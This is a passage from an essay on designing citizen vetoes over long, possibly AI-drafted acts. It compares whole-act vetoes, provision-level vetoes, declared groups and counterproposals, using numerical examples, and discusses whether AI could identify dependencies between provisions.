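| Data standard | 1 |
| Exemption from inspections | −3 |

If all citizens are typical and strike whatever has a negative value when they look at it by itself, the result depends on what they are allowed to strike.

| What citizens may strike | What they strike | What the rest is worth |
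|---|---|---|
| Only the whole act | Nothing | 2 |
| Any of the four provisions | The levy and the exemption | 1 |
| Any of three units: the levy with the grants, the data standard, the exemption | The exemption | 5 |
| Either of two units: the levy with the grants and the exemption, the data standard | Nothing | 2 |

If citizens can veto only the whole act, they keep it, exemption included, because 2 is better than nothing. If they can strike any provision, they remove the exemption but also the levy, and without the levy the grants are worthless. (The remainder can be even worse if the duty to spend the money survives, as Oregon found with its rest areas.) Grouping the levy with the grants avoids both problems, because citizens keep the pair, which is worth 4, and can still strike the exemption.

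But somebody has to decide on the groups. If the drafter may group the exemption with the levy and the grants, that unit is worth 1 and survives, so citizens are left with the exemption, as they would be under a veto of the whole act. The drafter could even make the exemption somewhat worse, because citizens will tolerate it as long as its harm to them is less than the value of the other provisions in its unit. That value is 5 under a veto of the whole act and 4 when the data standard is in a separate unit, so a veto over groups that the drafter chooses takes away very little of the drafter's power.

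The second row also assumes that most citizens would strike the levy, but they may not. A citizen who knows that the grants need the levy has no reason to strike it, since doing so turns a gain of 4 into nothing. If most citizens understand the connection, they strike only the exemption and end up with 5, without any grouping. If the probability that most of them understand it is p, free choice among the four provisions is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, on average. That is more than the whole-act veto is worth whenever p is above one quarter.

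The damage in this example comes from voters not knowing how the provisions are connected. Printing "this levy pays for the insulation grants" on the ballot might prevent much of it, and the drafter could not hide the exemption inside a group. Such a warning works less well when voters expect the government to find the money elsewhere, as some opponents of Oregon's gas tax did.

Because everyone in the example has the same preferences, letting citizens veto provisions separately can never leave them worse off than a veto over the whole act, if they understand how the provisions are connected. That guarantee doesn't hold when citizens disagree. Jones and colleagues found that a hostile agenda setter who controls how issues are grouped can give the minority its way on almost every issue.

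### Twenty provisions and a five percent risk

Real acts are longer than this, and AI may make them longer still. Suppose an act has 20 provisions, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being unacceptable to a majority. The chance that all 20 are acceptable is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so about 64 percent of such acts would contain at least one unacceptable provision.

| Provisions in the act | 5% risk for each | 1% risk for each | 0.1% risk for each |
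|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 664, as in Milei's first omnibus bill | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 49% |

Better drafting helps, but greater length can cancel the improvement. An act with 100 provisions, each with a 1 percent chance of being bad, is about as likely to contain a bad provision as an act with 20 provisions, each with a 5 percent chance.

The risks may not be independent. If one model drafts the whole act from one set of instructions, a misunderstanding could spoil several provisions at once. Bad provisions would then cluster, and fewer than 64 percent of acts would contain any. In the extreme case, all 20 provisions are bad in 5 percent of acts and the rest are clean, so a whole veto could block every bad provision without losing any good ones.

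How much citizens lose with a whole veto depends on how bad the unacceptable provisions are. If risks are again independent and each acceptable provision is worth 1, an average act would be worth 19 after citizens struck every unacceptable provision.

- If an unacceptable provision costs 3, a whole act is worth less than nothing only when it contains at least six of them, which happens about once in 3,000 acts. Citizens therefore almost never use the veto. They put up with one bad provision per act on average and end up with 16 instead of 19.
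- If an unacceptable provision costs 30, a single one is enough to make citizens reject the whole act. They reject 64 percent of all acts, along with the good provisions in them, and end up with about 7 on average instead of 19.

When flaws are mild, a veto on the whole package loses only a sixth of the value, and voters answer one question instead of 20. Provision-by-provision vetoes matter much more when a flaw is serious enough to make voters reject the whole package. An exemption from safety inspections could be that serious, but an awkward definition probably isn't.

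No electorate could vote on every provision. A legislature that passed 100 such acts a year would produce 2,000 provisions, while Swiss voters usually decide around ten federal questions a year. Petitions reduce the number of votes, because citizens vote only on what someone challenges. But if each provision has a 5 percent risk of being bad, about 100 of the 2,000 would be. If petitioners forced a vote on each of those, the ballots would be far longer than any in Switzerland. If collecting signatures were too expensive, most of the bad provisions would stay in force.

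### Four designs

A country that wanted a popular veto over AI-drafted policy could limit the veto to whole acts or let petitioners target any provision. It could also make the drafter declare which provisions belong together, and let opponents challenge those groups before a court or an independent panel. Or it could let citizens submit a rival version of the act, as Bern does.

| | Who draws the line | How people can game it | Which bargains it breaks | Questions for voters on a 20-provision act |
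|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole veto | The drafter | Attach riders to popular provisions | None, unless voters reject the act | 1 |
| Free partial veto | The petitioners | Strike the costs and keep the benefits | Any bargain with a part that would lose alone | Up to 20 |
| Declared groups, open to challenge | The drafter, subject to a ruling | Tie a rider to something useful | Bargains between provisions that work independently | One for each group that a petition targets |
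| Counterproposals | The sponsors of each rival text | Reopen deals or crowd the ballot | Some, especially those with votes to spare | 3 with one rival text, 6 with two, 10 with three |

AI affects each design differently. The whole veto becomes less useful as acts grow, for the reasons in the previous calculation. Its one remaining advantage is that voters can always tell what a No will do.

If citizens could veto parts of an act, the rules would need to set the smallest part they can strike. Promoters of Italian referendums had to find their deletions by hand, but an AI model could test huge numbers of deletions in a long act and find those that leave a rule its user wants. Limiting petitions to whole provisions would prevent most of this. It would also give drafters a reason to write fewer, longer provisions, much as legislators merge budget items to protect them from an item veto.

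Easy drafting causes the most trouble for counterproposals. There are more than a million ways to keep some parts of a 20-provision package and drop others, even without changing the wording. In Zurich, rival texts from just two parties led to six questions about one tax law. When anybody can generate a polished alternative in an afternoon, only the signature requirement keeps the ballot short. A country could raise the requirement or admit only the rival text with the most signatures, but then voters with a different objection would again have to vote on the package as a whole.

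Declared groups do best in the four-provision example, provided the challenge works. The panel would decide whether the grants could operate without the exemption. That is narrower than deciding whether insulation grants and safety inspections share a subject, the kind of question that divided Washington's judges. The grants could operate without the exemption, so it would become a separate unit. The levy and the grants would stay together because the grants have no other source of money.

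A drafter could still get around this by creating a real dependency. The act could, for example, let only the exempted company administer the grants and make the exemption a term of its contract. The panel would then have to ask whether another company could do the job, and so judge policy as well as text. No written definition of "dependent" is likely to anticipate every such link, so the panel would need some freedom to reject artificial ones.

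This design also undoes useful logrolls. In Hasen and Matsusaka's example, neither project needs the other to operate, so a challenger could have them separated and voters would strike both. The panel could let legislators register a political bargain as a group, but sponsors of a rider would then call the rider part of a bargain too.

### Whether it matters that AI wrote the text

The best reason to protect a package is that people bargained over it. An AI-drafted provision that nobody requested was not part of any bargain. If Porto Alegre's voters could have struck the exemption from water bills, no councillor would have lost something promised in return for a vote. Much of what an agency generates in 20 minutes is probably similar, and letting citizens veto individual provisions of such text would break few bargains.

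But legislators can trade votes over sections that a model wrote just as they can over any others. AI authorship matters only as a clue to whether anyone bargained over the text, and citizens often don't have that clue. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling points out that US agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific regulations and that readers may not detect it. Someone who wants to challenge regulations on this ground therefore can't tell which ones to challenge. If a country allowed a finer veto only for AI-drafted laws, it would give drafters another reason not to disclose that they used AI.

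A proposal in California has the same difficulty. In December 2026 Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the State Assembly, announced a constitutional amendment on the use of AI in lawmaking. It would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber and then the voters' approval. Legislators could still use AI for research and analysis, but a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it. Krell did not explain to NPR who would determine whether that had happened, or how.

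As Krell describes it, the remedy also applies to the whole law. Suppose legislators argued for weeks over 19 provisions and accepted the twentieth from a model without reading it. Voiding the act would throw away the 19 decisions that people made. Judging whether a model assisted or replaced human judgment is easier for a single provision than for a whole act, because legislators may have thought hard about one section and not at all about the next.

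### Could AI find where an act divides?

Free partial vetoes and declared groups would both work better if someone could reliably tell which provisions depend on each other. AI might help determine whether one provision still works without another and, separately, whether voters' opinions of one depend on the other.

Governments already use or plan tools for related tasks. The United Arab Emirates wants its digital twin to reveal "gaps, conflicts and redundancies" in its law, Pinsent Masons reports, and Albania's justice ministry uses AI to find laws that overlap, according to IE University. Sanders and Schneier expect models to be good at noticing, for instance, that a long insurance bill repeats a list of disasters many times but omits one of them in one place. A model that can do this can probably also connect a section that puts money into a fund with another that spends it.

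Connections outside the text are harder to identify. Oregon's act could not show which services the transportation department would cut without the new money. Answering that requires predicting what officials will do.

No published test appears to have measured how well a model can identify which provisions of an act can stand alone. The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, plans a 12-month comparison of five AI tools in fiscal year 2027, according to Legis1, but these are general products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, suggested to McQue that researchers could have trained people and models check the same draft bills for errors and compare the results.

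A similar test could use past partial vetoes. Researchers would give a model the original act and the sections that voters struck, and ask what would stop working. A good answer would identify the unfunded rest areas in Oregon and the missing scholarship program in Nebraska. There are few such cases, though, and recent models' training data may include accounts of them, so researchers would also need invented acts or new ones.

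Estimating voters' preferences is a much bigger task. The kind of poll that needed 32 questions for Tulsa's four proposals would need more than ten million for an act with 20 provisions. Even a poll that checked only pairs of provisions would have to cover 190 pairs. A model could read the act and suggest the five or ten pairs most likely to matter, and pollsters could then ask voters about those. That seems a sensible use of AI even if its suggestions are imperfect, since missing a pair leaves no one worse informed.

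Replacing the poll with a model's guess about what people would say is riskier. A wrong guess would determine which choices voters get, and they might never learn that one had been left out.

Accurate estimates of voters' opinions could also help a hostile agenda setter. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer need a complete table of those opinions to find a package that survives a vote, and the agenda setter needs the same table to defeat the majority. No drafter who faces millions of voters has one. A government that accurately modeled how citizens combine their opinions would remove that obstacle, so outsiders would need access to the same estimates to check how it groups provisions.

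The rules for disagreeing with a model also matter. Officials at the housing department had to justify rejecting the model's advice. If a panel treated a model's grouping of provisions the same way, citizens who wanted to strike the exemption from safety inspections would first have to prove the model wrong. It would be safer to keep provisions separate unless the drafter can show that one fails without the other.
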